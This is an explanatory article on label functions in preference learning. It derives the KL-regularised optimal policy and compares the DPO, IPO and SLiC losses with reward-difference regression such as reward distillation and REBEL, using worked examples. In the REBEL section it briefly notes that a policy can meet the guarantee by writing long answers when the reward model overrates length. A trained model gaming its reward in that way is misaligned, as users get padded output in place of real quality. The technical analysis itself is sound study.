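# Label functions in preference learning: real-valued targets for reward differences

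## What a label function is and what the policy learns from it

In preference learning, a *label function* takes a prompt and two responses and returns a real number that estimates how much better the first response is than the second. These numbers are useful in post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, when developers adjust it toward responses that people prefer. The data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses and, usually, a record of which response a rater chose.

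That record gives the order of the two responses but not the size of the gap between them. The record is the same whether a correct proof is compared with one containing a small slip or with gibberish. A label function supplies the size of the gap, which turns training into a regression problem. The model's probabilities imply a gap for each pair, and training moves that implied gap toward the label.

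The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The *reference policy* is a fixed model, normally the one training starts from. A *reward* r(y) is a number measuring the quality of response y to a given prompt.

### From preferences to reward differences

The usual bridge between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that a rater prefers y1 to y2 to be

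P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Turning the formula around gives the form that matters most for labels, which *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) states for a preference probability p:

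log[p/(1 − p)] = r(y1) − r(y2).

The left side is the log-odds of the preference. So anyone who knows the probability also knows the reward difference, provided the model holds.

Labels can be hard, soft or real-valued. A *hard label* records which response the rater preferred, y1 or y2. A *soft label* is a probability between 0 and 1 that y1 is preferred. A *real-valued label* is a number on the scale of the reward itself, positive if y1 is better and negative if y2 is. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, creates a simple soft label by replacing a hard label y, equal to 0 or 1, with 0.9y + 0.05, so that a recorded win becomes a 95% probability. The matching real-valued label would be the log-odds of 95%, which are 2.94. A probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so no finite real-valued label matches it.

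Converting preferences to reward differences with the Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences depend only on reward differences and are transitive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both assumptions. The logistic curve is also only one option, and *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates others with their inverses. With a sine curve, an 88% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.87, compared with 2 for the logistic curve. The same vote can therefore produce quite different labels, depending on an unchecked assumption about raters. A label that comes directly from a numerical reward avoids this conversion, and the derivation below doesn't need Bradley-Terry.

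### The policy that a reward implies

Training on the reward alone can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[policy(y)/reference(y)] over responses y drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number beta sets the strength of the penalty.

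This objective has an exact solution, and the proof is short. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the DPO method of training on preferences without a separate reward model, gives it in an appendix. Fix one prompt and write the objective as a sum over all responses:

sum of policy(y) × { r(y) − beta × log[policy(y)/reference(y)] }.

Dividing by −beta turns the maximisation into a minimisation, of

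sum of policy(y) × { log[policy(y)/reference(y)] − r(y)/beta }.

Because r(y)/beta is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/beta), the two terms merge into one logarithm:

sum of policy(y) × log{ policy(y) / [reference(y) × exp(r(y)/beta)] }.

The bracket in the denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it added up to 1. In general it adds up to some other number, Z, which depends on the prompt but not on the policy. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

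optimal(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z.

In terms of this distribution, the quantity to minimise is KL(policy, optimal) − log Z. The policy does not affect log Z, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals this distribution, which is therefore the unique optimum. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

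Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and beta is 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | exp(reward/beta) | Optimal probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.333 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by its sum, 11.107. The optimal policy still produces the worst response 9% of the time because of the penalty. It scores about 1.31 on the objective. A policy that always answered A would get the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 3, about 1.10, for a score of 0.90, which is lower than the reference policy's score of 1.

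### Why the method compares two responses

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = beta × log[optimal(y)/reference(y)] + beta × log Z.

One could try to train on this equation directly, one response at a time. The obstacle is Z, a sum over every response the model could possibly write. With three responses it is trivial; for a language model it is out of reach. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, begin from the single-response equation, meet this obstacle, and get around it by subtraction. Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two of them:

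r(y1) − r(y2) = beta × { log[optimal(y1)/reference(y1)] − log[optimal(y2)/reference(y2)] }.

For any policy, optimal or not, the expression in braces is the *log-ratio difference*, h. Computing h takes four probabilities, all of which a language model supplies. The product beta × h is the *implicit reward difference*, the reward difference for which the policy would be optimal. In the example, the reference terms are equal, so h for A and B is log(0.665/0.245), or about 1, which matches the gap between their rewards.

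The same cancellation means that only relative rewards matter. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the differences between those rewards, and *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that it does not change the optimal policy either.

### The regression and its minimiser

A label function L assigns each pair a target, and the training loss is

mean of (beta × h − L)² over the training pairs.

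Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use this loss with L equal to the difference between two scores from a reward function. Gao and colleagues use it in repeated rounds, with the current policy becoming the reference at the start of each round. Losses other than the square also work. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how to take any loss that statisticians use to learn a reward difference, such as the logistic or hinge loss, and replace the reward difference with the log-ratio difference.

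In the running example, the exact labels are 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C, and 2 for A against C. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every h is zero and the loss is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The slope of each squared error with respect to the implicit difference is 2(beta × h − L), so the slope for A against C is initially twice as large in magnitude as the slope for either other pair. Each slope shrinks toward zero as the implicit difference approaches the label, and changes sign if the difference exceeds the label. The loss is zero at the probabilities in the table.

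Real labels are noisy. Two raters, or one rater on two days, may give the same pair different numbers. Let m be the average label for a particular pair. Writing beta × h − L as (beta × h − m) − (L − m) and squaring gives, on average,

(beta × h − m)² + variance of L.

The cross term vanishes because L − m averages to zero, and the variance does not depend on the policy. So if the implicit difference could take any value for each pair independently, its best value would be m, the average label. Suppose the correct label for A against B is 1, but half the raters give 0 and the other half give 2. The average is still 1, so the target is unchanged, although the loss on that pair can no longer fall below 1. If all the raters make the same error, however, m shifts and the policy learns the whole error.

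This describes averages over unlimited data. Fisch and colleagues point out that practical datasets have one annotation per pair, or at most a few, while policies can have billions of parameters. A policy that flexible can fit the noise in a single label as easily as the signal.

### Labels that fit together

The implicit differences are not in fact free to vary independently, because they all come from one policy. The same holds for any set of labels that come from one reward, and it imposes two rules:

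L(y2, y1) = −L(y1, y2)

L(y1, y3) = L(y1, y2) + L(y2, y3)

Both rules follow from writing each label as a difference of rewards. In the sum, r(y2) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. Conversely, any labels that obey both rules are differences of some reward. One such reward assigns zero to an arbitrarily chosen response and assigns every other response its label against that one.

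The sign rule is easy to enforce, since one can label each pair in one order and negate the number for the other. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a setting in which swapping the responses flips the binary label and the learned score must be a difference of two rewards. When the labels follow the sign rule, Fisch and colleagues' loss has the same value whichever response comes first.

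Additivity is harder to guarantee when raters or models judge each pair separately. For example, the labels for A against B and B against C might both be exact at 1, while A against C is labeled 1.4, perhaps because the rating scale runs out at the top. No policy can match all three labels. With equal weight on the three pairs, least squares spreads the discrepancy of 0.6 evenly and gives fitted differences of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, so the one bad label distorts the fit on the two pairs with good labels. If the labels form a cycle, where A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 1, the best fit sets every difference to zero, and the policy stays at the reference despite the strong preferences in the labels.

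### When the fit gives the optimal policy

Fisch and colleagues prove, under strict conditions, that minimising the regression loss yields a policy that is optimal for the KL-penalised objective, for any positive beta. The proof assumes that the labels are differences of the true reward, which must be deterministic and finite, and that the loss is minimised over all possible policies. It also assumes that the reference policy gives every response a non-zero probability, and that every pair of responses has a non-zero probability of being sampled for training.

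According to the averaging argument, labels need to be right only on average for each pair, but the policy must be able to fit them. Gao and colleagues expect large Transformers, the networks behind current language models, to be flexible enough, which is plausible but unproven. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) has a related result for binary preferences. Training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as training directly with DPO if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policies can imply.

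The remaining condition is *coverage*, which is how well the training pairs include the responses that a good policy would produce. With exact labels, it is enough that a chain of comparisons connects all the responses. The labels add up, so those for A against B and B against C determine the label for A against C. Without such a chain, the loss does not determine a single policy. If the only training pair is A against B, with its correct label of 1, then any policy that makes A e times as likely as B has a loss of zero. One such policy gives A a probability of 0.0073, B 0.0027 and C, the worst response, 0.99. The labels do not constrain C's probability, which in a real language model depends on how the model generalises, because the responses share parameters.

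*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) measures coverage with a coefficient. For a policy that always gives one particular response to each prompt, the coefficient is the average over prompts of 1 divided by that response's reference probability. In the three-response example, it is 3 whichever response the policy gives. If the best response had a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, the coefficient for a policy that always gives it would be 1,000. For a learner that picks the response with the highest estimated reward, the paper's guarantee depends on a worst-case coefficient over a set of candidate responses. A pessimistic learner, which discounts estimates that rest on little data, needs coverage only of the optimal policy, but it is harder to implement.

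Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable for preference data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound for every purely offline method, meaning one that learns from a fixed dataset without drawing new responses from the policy during training. A real-valued label can hold more information than a recorded preference, so the bound's exact value does not carry over to such labels, but even an exact label for responses A and B contains no information about a third response C.

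### Names in the literature

"Label function" is not an established term, and searches found no paper that uses it in this sense. Fisch and colleagues call their method "reward model distillation", by analogy with training a small model to copy a larger one. Gao and colleagues use the phrase "regressing relative rewards". Su and colleagues use "reward difference approximation", and place it between methods that need a reward for each response and methods that need only preferences.

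*Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) uses "reward labels" to mean values attached to the steps of single trajectories, +1 in the preferred one and −1 in the rejected one, whereas a label function gives a target for the reward difference between two responses. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) defines a real-valued function of a pair whose sign estimates the binary label. That function is the prediction that training produces, while a label function supplies the target. Fisch and colleagues and Su and colleagues both treat IPO, a method that fits every recorded preference to the same constant, as a special or relaxed case of the regression.

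## Binary labels read as numerical targets

Most preference datasets record only which response won, so the training loss has to set the size of the gap. Each of the three standard losses assigns a penalty to the implicit reward difference for a pair. The difference at which the penalty stops falling acts as the same label for every pair in the data.

### Three losses in one notation

Let z be the implicit reward difference, beta × h, with the winner as the first response. Training starts at z = 0 because the policy initially equals the reference, and z rises as the winner gains probability relative to the loser.

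DPO follows from the Bradley-Terry model, and its loss is the negative logarithm of σ(z), the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO (identity preference optimisation), which uses the squared distance between z and a fixed number. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss from support vector machines, which are classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between two groups.

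| Method | Loss | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 3 | Loss is lowest at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | −0.50 | −0.05 | no finite z |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | −2 | 4 | z = 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 | any z of 1 or more |

Training moves z in the direction that reduces the loss. At z = 3, DPO still raises z slightly, SLiC leaves it unchanged, and IPO lowers it.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* places all three in one family, f(beta × h), where f is a function from the theory of binary classification. Ideally, a classifier would minimise the number of pairs on which z has the wrong sign. That count is a step function with no useful slope, so statisticians replace it with a convex curve, which must fall at z = 0 so that the first training step favours the winner. Many curves qualify, including some that no existing preference method used, such as the exponential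 loss e^(−z) and a truncated quadratic that follows IPO's curve below 1 and stays at zero above it. The paper sorts these losses by their behaviour at large z. The logistic and exponential losses keep falling as z increases, so z keeps growing at a shrinking rate, while the squared, hinge and truncated losses stop or reverse that growth.

These differences matter less early in training. Near z = 0, any smooth loss in the family is approximately a parabola with its minimum at −f′(0)/f″(0). The logistic loss has slope −1/2 and curvature 1/4 at z = 0, so the minimum is at 2. The first DPO updates therefore resemble regression on a label of 2, twice IPO's label. The approximation gets worse as z grows, and at z = 2, where the parabola's slope is 0, the logistic loss still has a slope of −0.12.

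The hinge loss in the table modifies the original. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied the threshold to log[policy(winner)/policy(loser)], with no reference policy, and set the threshold to 1 in their experiments. A separate term, which raises the probability of a chosen target text, kept the model near its starting point. In this version, a pair contributes no ranking loss at the start of training if its winner is already at least e times as likely as its loser. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) divided each probability by its value under the reference policy, which gives the form in the table. All three losses are now options in TRL, an open-source training library. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes beta in the hinge loss as the reciprocal of the margin, so the loss is zero once h is at least 1/beta.

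A target for z is a target for the change from the reference policy, and that change may be too small to make the winner more likely than the loser. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes this point about IPO. Suppose the reference policy makes the loser 10 times as likely as the winner, and beta is 1. IPO's loss is zero when the odds have moved toward the winner by a factor of e, which leaves the loser 3.7 times as likely as the winner. With beta at 0.1, the factor is e^10, about 22,000, which makes the winner far more likely than the loser.

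### DPO on a pair with one label

DPO does have a finite target when raters disagree. If a fraction p of them choose y1, the average loss, now with y1 rather than the winner as the first response, is

p × log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + e^z).

The expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted reward difference z equals log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the first response is preferred. Under Bradley-Terry, this value is the true reward difference. If four out of five votes favor the first response, the estimate of p is 0.8 and the target is 1.39. If there is only one vote and it favors the first response, the estimate is p = 1 and the target is infinite.

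Small samples of raters are often unanimous even when opinion is divided. Azar and colleagues use the example of a response that 80% of raters prefer to the alternative. If three raters judge the pair, they all agree about 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and in those cases DPO's target for the reward difference is infinite.

Fisch and colleagues extend this to a whole dataset, assuming that no response appears in more than one training pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. In Proposition 1, they state that for every training pair and any positive beta, h goes to infinity at every global minimum of the DPO loss. This happens because each pair's loss falls toward zero as its h grows and, since the pairs share no responses, raising h on one pair never lowers it on another.

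Under Corollary 1, if every reference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the policies that minimize the loss put all their probability on responses that never lost in the training data. Each winner keeps some non-zero probability, but responses that never lost also include everything outside the dataset, and the corollary sets no positive lower limit on the winners' share.

Suppose a winner W, a loser L and an unseen response U each have a reference probability of one third, and beta is 1. A policy that gives W 99% and L 1% has a DPO loss of 0.01. A second policy gives W a probability of one in a million, L one in a trillion, and U nearly everything else. This policy almost never produces W, but it makes W a million times as likely as L, so h is 13.8 and the loss is 0.000001, ten thousand times smaller than the first policy's.

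Raising beta does not change this. With a larger beta, a smaller h is enough to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.01 requires an h of 4.6 at beta = 1 and 0.46 at beta = 10, but at both points the slope is still negative and h continues to rise. Fisch and colleagues conclude that beta can slow the approach to the degenerate policy but cannot change where training ends up. The KL-penalised objective leads to the same conclusion. With two equally likely responses, dropping the losing one entirely incurs a finite penalty of 0.69 × beta, whereas a preference of 100% corresponds to an infinite reward difference under Bradley-Terry.

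IPO's target is finite, so beta still has an effect. In the same two-response case, the winner's final probability is σ(1/beta), which is 99% at beta = 0.2, 73% at beta = 1 and 52% at beta = 10. Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses, with one recorded preference per pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as the penalty grew.

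Both losses determine only the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, as with the single training pair in the previous section. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse of winners' probabilities to the lack of a constraint on the winner's own probability.

Fisch and colleagues use a toy policy that picks each word independently to show how training can cause the collapse. Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "clear" and "vague", all equally likely at first, and that "good clear" beats "good vague". "Good" appears in both texts, so its score doesn't change, while each DPO step raises the score of "clear" and lowers that of "vague" by the same amount. The winner's probability rises at first from 11%, but by h = 8 it has fallen to 2%, and "clear clear", which nobody rated, has 96%. IPO with beta = 1 stops at h = 1, where the winner is at 16%. With beta = 0.1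 it stops at h = 10, where the winner is below 1%, so a finite target protects the policy only if it is also small.

It is less certain how closely this resembles real training, because a language model has no separate parameter for each response, so what it learns on one pair affects the others. Fisch and colleagues reply that large policies trained on so few annotations per pair come close enough to their assumption for the warning to apply. *Generalized Preference Optimization* treats the problem as less serious, on the grounds that real preferences are almost never deterministic and that losses that never stop decreasing then behave reasonably well. Developers also usually stop training long before any limit. Azar and colleagues add that the separate reward model in conventional pipelines gives some protection, because in practice it underfits and returns finite scores. Fisch and colleagues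 build on this by using such scores as labels in their remedy.

### What labels of +1 and −1 teach

IPO fits directly into the regression of the previous section. Its label function gives +1 if y1 won and −1 if y1 lost, and its loss is (beta × h − L)². Since squared error pulls the fit toward the average label, the question is what these labels average to. If raters prefer y1 with probability p, the average is

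p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Under Bradley-Terry, p is σ(d) for a true reward difference d, and

2σ(d) − 1 = (1 − e^(−d))/(1 + e^(−d)) = tanh(d/2).

The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out toward 1.

| True reward difference | Probability of winning | Average label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
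| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |

When the true difference is small, the average label is about half of it. Rescaling would correct this error, but not the error at large differences. Increasing the true difference from 4 to 8 adds only 0.035 to the average label, so collecting more votes will not make the fit treat the two cases very differently.

The averages also break the additivity rule. For example, if responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and beta = 1, the average labels are 0.462 for A against B, 0.462 for B against C, and 0.762 for A against C. Additivity would require the third label to equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.924. Least squares spreads the discrepancy of 0.163 evenly over the three pairs, lowering each of the two short gaps by 0.054 and raising the long one by 0.054.

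| | Exact labels | Labels of +1 and −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted gap, A − B | 1 | 0.408 |
| Fitted gap, B − C | 1 | 0.408 |
| Fitted gap, A − C | 2 | 0.816 |
| Probability of A | 0.665 | 0.475 |
| Probability of B | 0.245 | 0.316 |
| Probability of C | 0.090 | 0.210 |

The responses are in the right order, but the worst one is more than twice as likely as it should be. Because the rewards are evenly spaced, all three gaps have shrunk by the same factor, so a beta of 0.408 would restore the correct policy exactly.

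That remedy fails when the gaps between rewards are uneven. Suppose C is harmful, with a reward of −10. The correct policy at beta = 1 produces C about once in 220,000 responses. The binary labels barely change, because C was already losing most of its comparisons and now loses practically all of them. The fitted gaps are 0.308 for A over B and 0.846 for B over C, so the policy produces C 15% of the time. Lowering beta to 0.1 makes C very rare, but it also makes A 22 times as likely as B, instead of the correct 2.7 times.

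All of this assumes many votes per pair. If each pair gets only one vote, and that vote goes to the better response, every label is 1 and the fitted gaps are 0.667, 0.667 and 1.333, whatever the rewards are. At beta = 1, the policy's probabilities are 0.563, 0.289 and 0.148 for both the original rewards and the version with a harmful C.

### Win rate as the objective

Compression is an error only if the aim is to recover the Bradley-Terry reward, and IPO has a different stated aim. Azar and colleagues start from a general objective, the average of Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty of strength τ. Here p is the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison distribution, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, this is the usual reward objective. IPO sets Ψ to the identity, so its objective is the win rate minus the penalty. This objective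 does not depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it stays bounded when preferences are unanimous.

The optimal policy has the familiar exponential form, with the win rate in place of the reward, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes out. In terms of h,

h = (win rate of y1 − win rate of y2)/τ.

Azar and colleagues give a pair the target 1/τ when the first response won and 0 when it lost. The loss includes each recorded preference in both orders, and reversing the order flips the sign of h, so the loss for that preference is smallest when h = 1/(2τ). Setting this equal to the 1/beta target in the table of losses gives τ = beta/2.

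The result holds in the example. Against a response drawn uniformly from A, B and C, counting a tie with itself as half a win, A has a win rate of 0.704, B 0.500 and C 0.296. Dividing the gap of 0.204 between A and B by τ = 1/2 gives 0.408, the same as the least-squares fit. This match comes from fitting all the pairs together, and a single pair's fitted gap can differ from its average label. For A against C, the fitted gap is 0.816 and the average label was 0.762. The proof requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution. Many datasets don't meet this condition, including UltraFeedback-Binarized, which Asadi and colleagues use and which pairs the highest-scoring of four responses with a randomly selected one.

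Win rate is a sensible objective when the policy's job is to be chosen over a known alternative as often as possible, as in a head-to-head evaluation against a baseline model. It also makes sense when preferences are cyclic, because no reward can reproduce them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives cyclic preferences as a reason for building on IPO. Azar and colleagues object that log-odds give too much weight to near-certain wins, since moving from 95% to 98% counts as much as moving from 50% to 73%. Whether that is a fault depends on the application. For style or tone, the extra three points hardly matter. But if the remaining losses are dangerous answers, removing them may be the main goal, and win rate gives a dangerous answer the same weight as any other loss.

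A win rate also depends on which responses it is measured against. The fitted gap between A and B is about 0.30 if nearly all comparison responses are C and about 0.46 if nearly all are B, although the rewards of A and B are the same in both cases. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines IPO with comparison responses drawn from the reference policy, so the objective depends on the starting model. Later work draws them from a policy that changes during training. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising the IPO loss on fresh samples from the policy amounts to using self-play to find a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

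With enough labels, IPO and DPO rank responses in the same order but differ in the size of the reward gaps, provided the responses in each pair are independent draws from one distribution. At the exact minimum of DPO's loss, each response's fitted average win probability equals its observed one, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by win rate, as IPO's do. Azar and colleagues nevertheless report a case with four responses and partly cyclic preferences in which IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first, which beats the second 99% of the time. In the published payoffs the fourth response averages 69% and the first 50%, so under that sampling the exact minimum of DPO's loss would also rank the fourth above the first. The reported disagreement probably comes from how the authors sampled the pairs or from incomplete training.

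Asadi and colleagues interpret IPO as classification with a soft label. The policy implies a probability, σ(beta × h), that the winner is better. DPO fits this probability to a hard label of 1 using cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. IPO compares log-odds instead, and its target corresponds to a soft label of σ(1/2), or 0.62, if beta = τ. If beta = 2τ, as in the table of losses, the same policy corresponds to σ(1), or 0.73. Every pair gets the same soft label, so the label doesn't estimate how many raters would agree.

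On this reading, the finite target comes from the soft label, not the squared loss. Cross-entropy with a soft label of 0.9 also has a finite target, log 9 (about 2.2), and label smoothing is based on this. The soft label can vary from pair to pair. If each response comes with a score, the label can be σ(winner's score − loser's score). Putting that label into IPO's loss gives the reward-distillation regression of Fisch and colleagues.

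## Taking labels from a reward model

A reward model scores each response separately, so the difference between two scores can serve as a label that varies from pair to pair. The label might be 8 for a correct proof paired with gibberish and 0.1 for the same proof paired with a nearly identical one, whereas IPO would use a label of 1 for both pairs.

### The procedure

The developer trains a reward model on recorded preferences or picks an existing one. The usual training loss is the logistic loss from the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the difference between two scores, which puts the scores on the log-odds scale. The reward model then scores both responses in each training pair, and the label L is the first score minus the second. The developer then trains the policy with the regression loss (beta × h − L)².

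Suppose the reward model scores the two responses 3.1 and 1.8, so the label is 1.3. Let beta be 0.5. The reference policy gives the responses log-probabilities of −42.0 and −40.0, and partway through training the policy gives them −41.5 and −40.3. Then h is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, and the implicit reward difference is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Training keeps raising h toward 2.6, where the implicit difference equals the label.

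If the responses are fixed, the scores and the reference log-probabilities never change, so the developer can compute them once and store them. Each training step then needs only the policy's own log-probabilities. Fisch and colleagues point out that scoring runs in parallel and is much faster than generating text. The reward model can also be far larger than the policy, because the policy runs without it after training. Methods that generate new responses during training have to score each new response during training too.

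Human judgments enter only through the reward model, so the pairs used to train the policy do not need recorded preferences. A developer can make more pairs by sampling responses from a model. Sixteen scored responses to one prompt give 120 pairs, but only 15 of the reward differences are independent, and the rest follow by addition.

Using score differences as labels avoids an odd effect that Fisch and colleagues find in IPO. If the data show only that A beats B and B beats C, IPO with beta = 1 fits a gap of 2 between A and C. Adding a record that A beats C should strengthen the case for A, but it shrinks the gap to 1.33. With score differences as labels, adding the third pair does not change the fit, because the difference between A and C is always the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

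### Five versions

Several groups arrived at this regression at about the same time. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, call it value-based calibration. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, apply it to image generators under the name proximal reward difference prediction. Gao and colleagues repeat it in rounds and call the algorithm REBEL, while Fisch and colleagues study it on fixed data as reward distillation. Su and colleagues include it as one case of a theoretical scheme and call it "reward difference approximation". Le, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *iREPO*, use the same squared loss but compute the labels from annotators' votes instead of a reward model.

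| Method | Source of the responses | Reference policy | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-based calibration | Starting model, sampled once | Starting model | Score difference divided by the spread of scores for the prompt |
| Reward distillation | Any fixed dataset | Starting model | Score difference |
| REBEL | Current policy, for at least one response per pair | Policy at the start of the round | Score difference |
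| PRDP | Recent copy of the policy | Starting model | Score difference |
| Reward difference approximation | Current policy | None in the basic form | Score difference |

Mao and colleagues motivate their method with an example of three responses, two with almost the same reward and a third with a much higher one. A loss that uses only the order can leave the middle response closer in probability to the best response than to the worst, even though its reward is almost the same as the worst one's. They therefore sample several responses per prompt from the starting model, score them, and divide every score difference by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. This is equivalent to making the KL penalty proportional to that standard deviation. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.816, so the differences of 1, 1 and 2 become labels of 1.22, 1.22 and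 2.45.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences, since rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 give exactly the same labels as rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With only two responses per prompt, the standard deviation is half the gap between their rewards, so the label is always 2 and the method is the same as IPO with a different constant. The method therefore needs more than two responses per prompt to benefit from the scores.

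Mao and colleagues also replace the average over a prompt's pairs with a formula that gives more weight to pairs with large errors. At their settings and with the labels above, the pair containing the best and worst responses starts with billions of times the weight of either of the other pairs. In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the method beat order-based losses on an assistant dataset and a summarisation dataset. They lacked the computing power to keep generating new responses, so they sampled from the starting model instead.

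Su and colleagues prove that the regression on differences has the same optimum as methods that need the reward of every response. Their basic loss has no reference policy, so the optimal probability of a response is proportional to exp(reward/beta) alone. Two responses with equal rewards are then equally likely, even if one is ordinary English and the other is a string a language model would almost never write. A second form of the loss includes the reference policy and is the one suited to language models.

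### REBEL's rounds and its guarantee

In each round, REBEL samples two responses to each prompt, one from the current policy and the other from a base distribution, which can be a fixed dataset or the current policy again. A reward model scores both responses, and the regression uses the current policy as the reference.

Each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so the changes accumulate. If every fit is exact, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/beta) and rescales, so after T rounds the factor is exp(T × reward/beta). In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform starting policy and beta = 1, the best response has a probability of 67% after one round and 95% after three. Beta limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the original model. A developer who wants to limit that distance has to stop early or add a penalty to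 the reward.

Real fits are not exact, and Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for this. It has two main assumptions:

- In every round, the mean squared difference between the fitted reward difference and the label is at most ε, on pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs.
- The base distribution covers the policy used for comparison. The coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the comparison policy's probability and the base distribution's, and it must be finite.

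Then, for a suitable beta, at least one of the policies produced over T rounds has an average reward that falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant times

√(1/T) + √(C × ε).

The first assumption limits only the average error, so the fit may be poor on rare responses. This is much weaker than requiring an accurate fit everywhere, as the simplest analyses do, but it introduces the factor C into the bound. Ignoring the constant, an ε of 0.01 contributes 0.1 to the bound if C is 1, but 3.2 if C is 1,000, which could exceed the whole range of the rewards. Keeping the contribution at 0.1 would then require an ε of 0.00001. Gao and colleagues draw one response from the current policy because the bound would otherwise grow with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text.

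The theorem does not identify which round produced the good policy, so the developer still has to evaluate the policy from each round. It also measures performance by the same reward that supplied the labels. If a reward model overrates long answers, a policy can meet the guarantee partly by writing long answers.

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with human ones. The baselines included PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and an iterative version of DPO. This version used the same scores to pick the winner of each pair, then trained on that binary label with the DPO loss instead of REBEL's squared loss on score differences.

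| Method | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on the human preference data | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% |

The comparison with iterative DPO is the most informative about labels, because both methods generate fresh responses and use the same reward model. REBEL leads by 7 to 8 points, with standard deviations of about 1.3 across three seeds. REBEL also moved somewhat further from the starting model, which might account for part of the lead. Its KL was 32.6 against iterative DPO's 29.7 at the smaller model size, and 29.0 against 28.1 at the larger.

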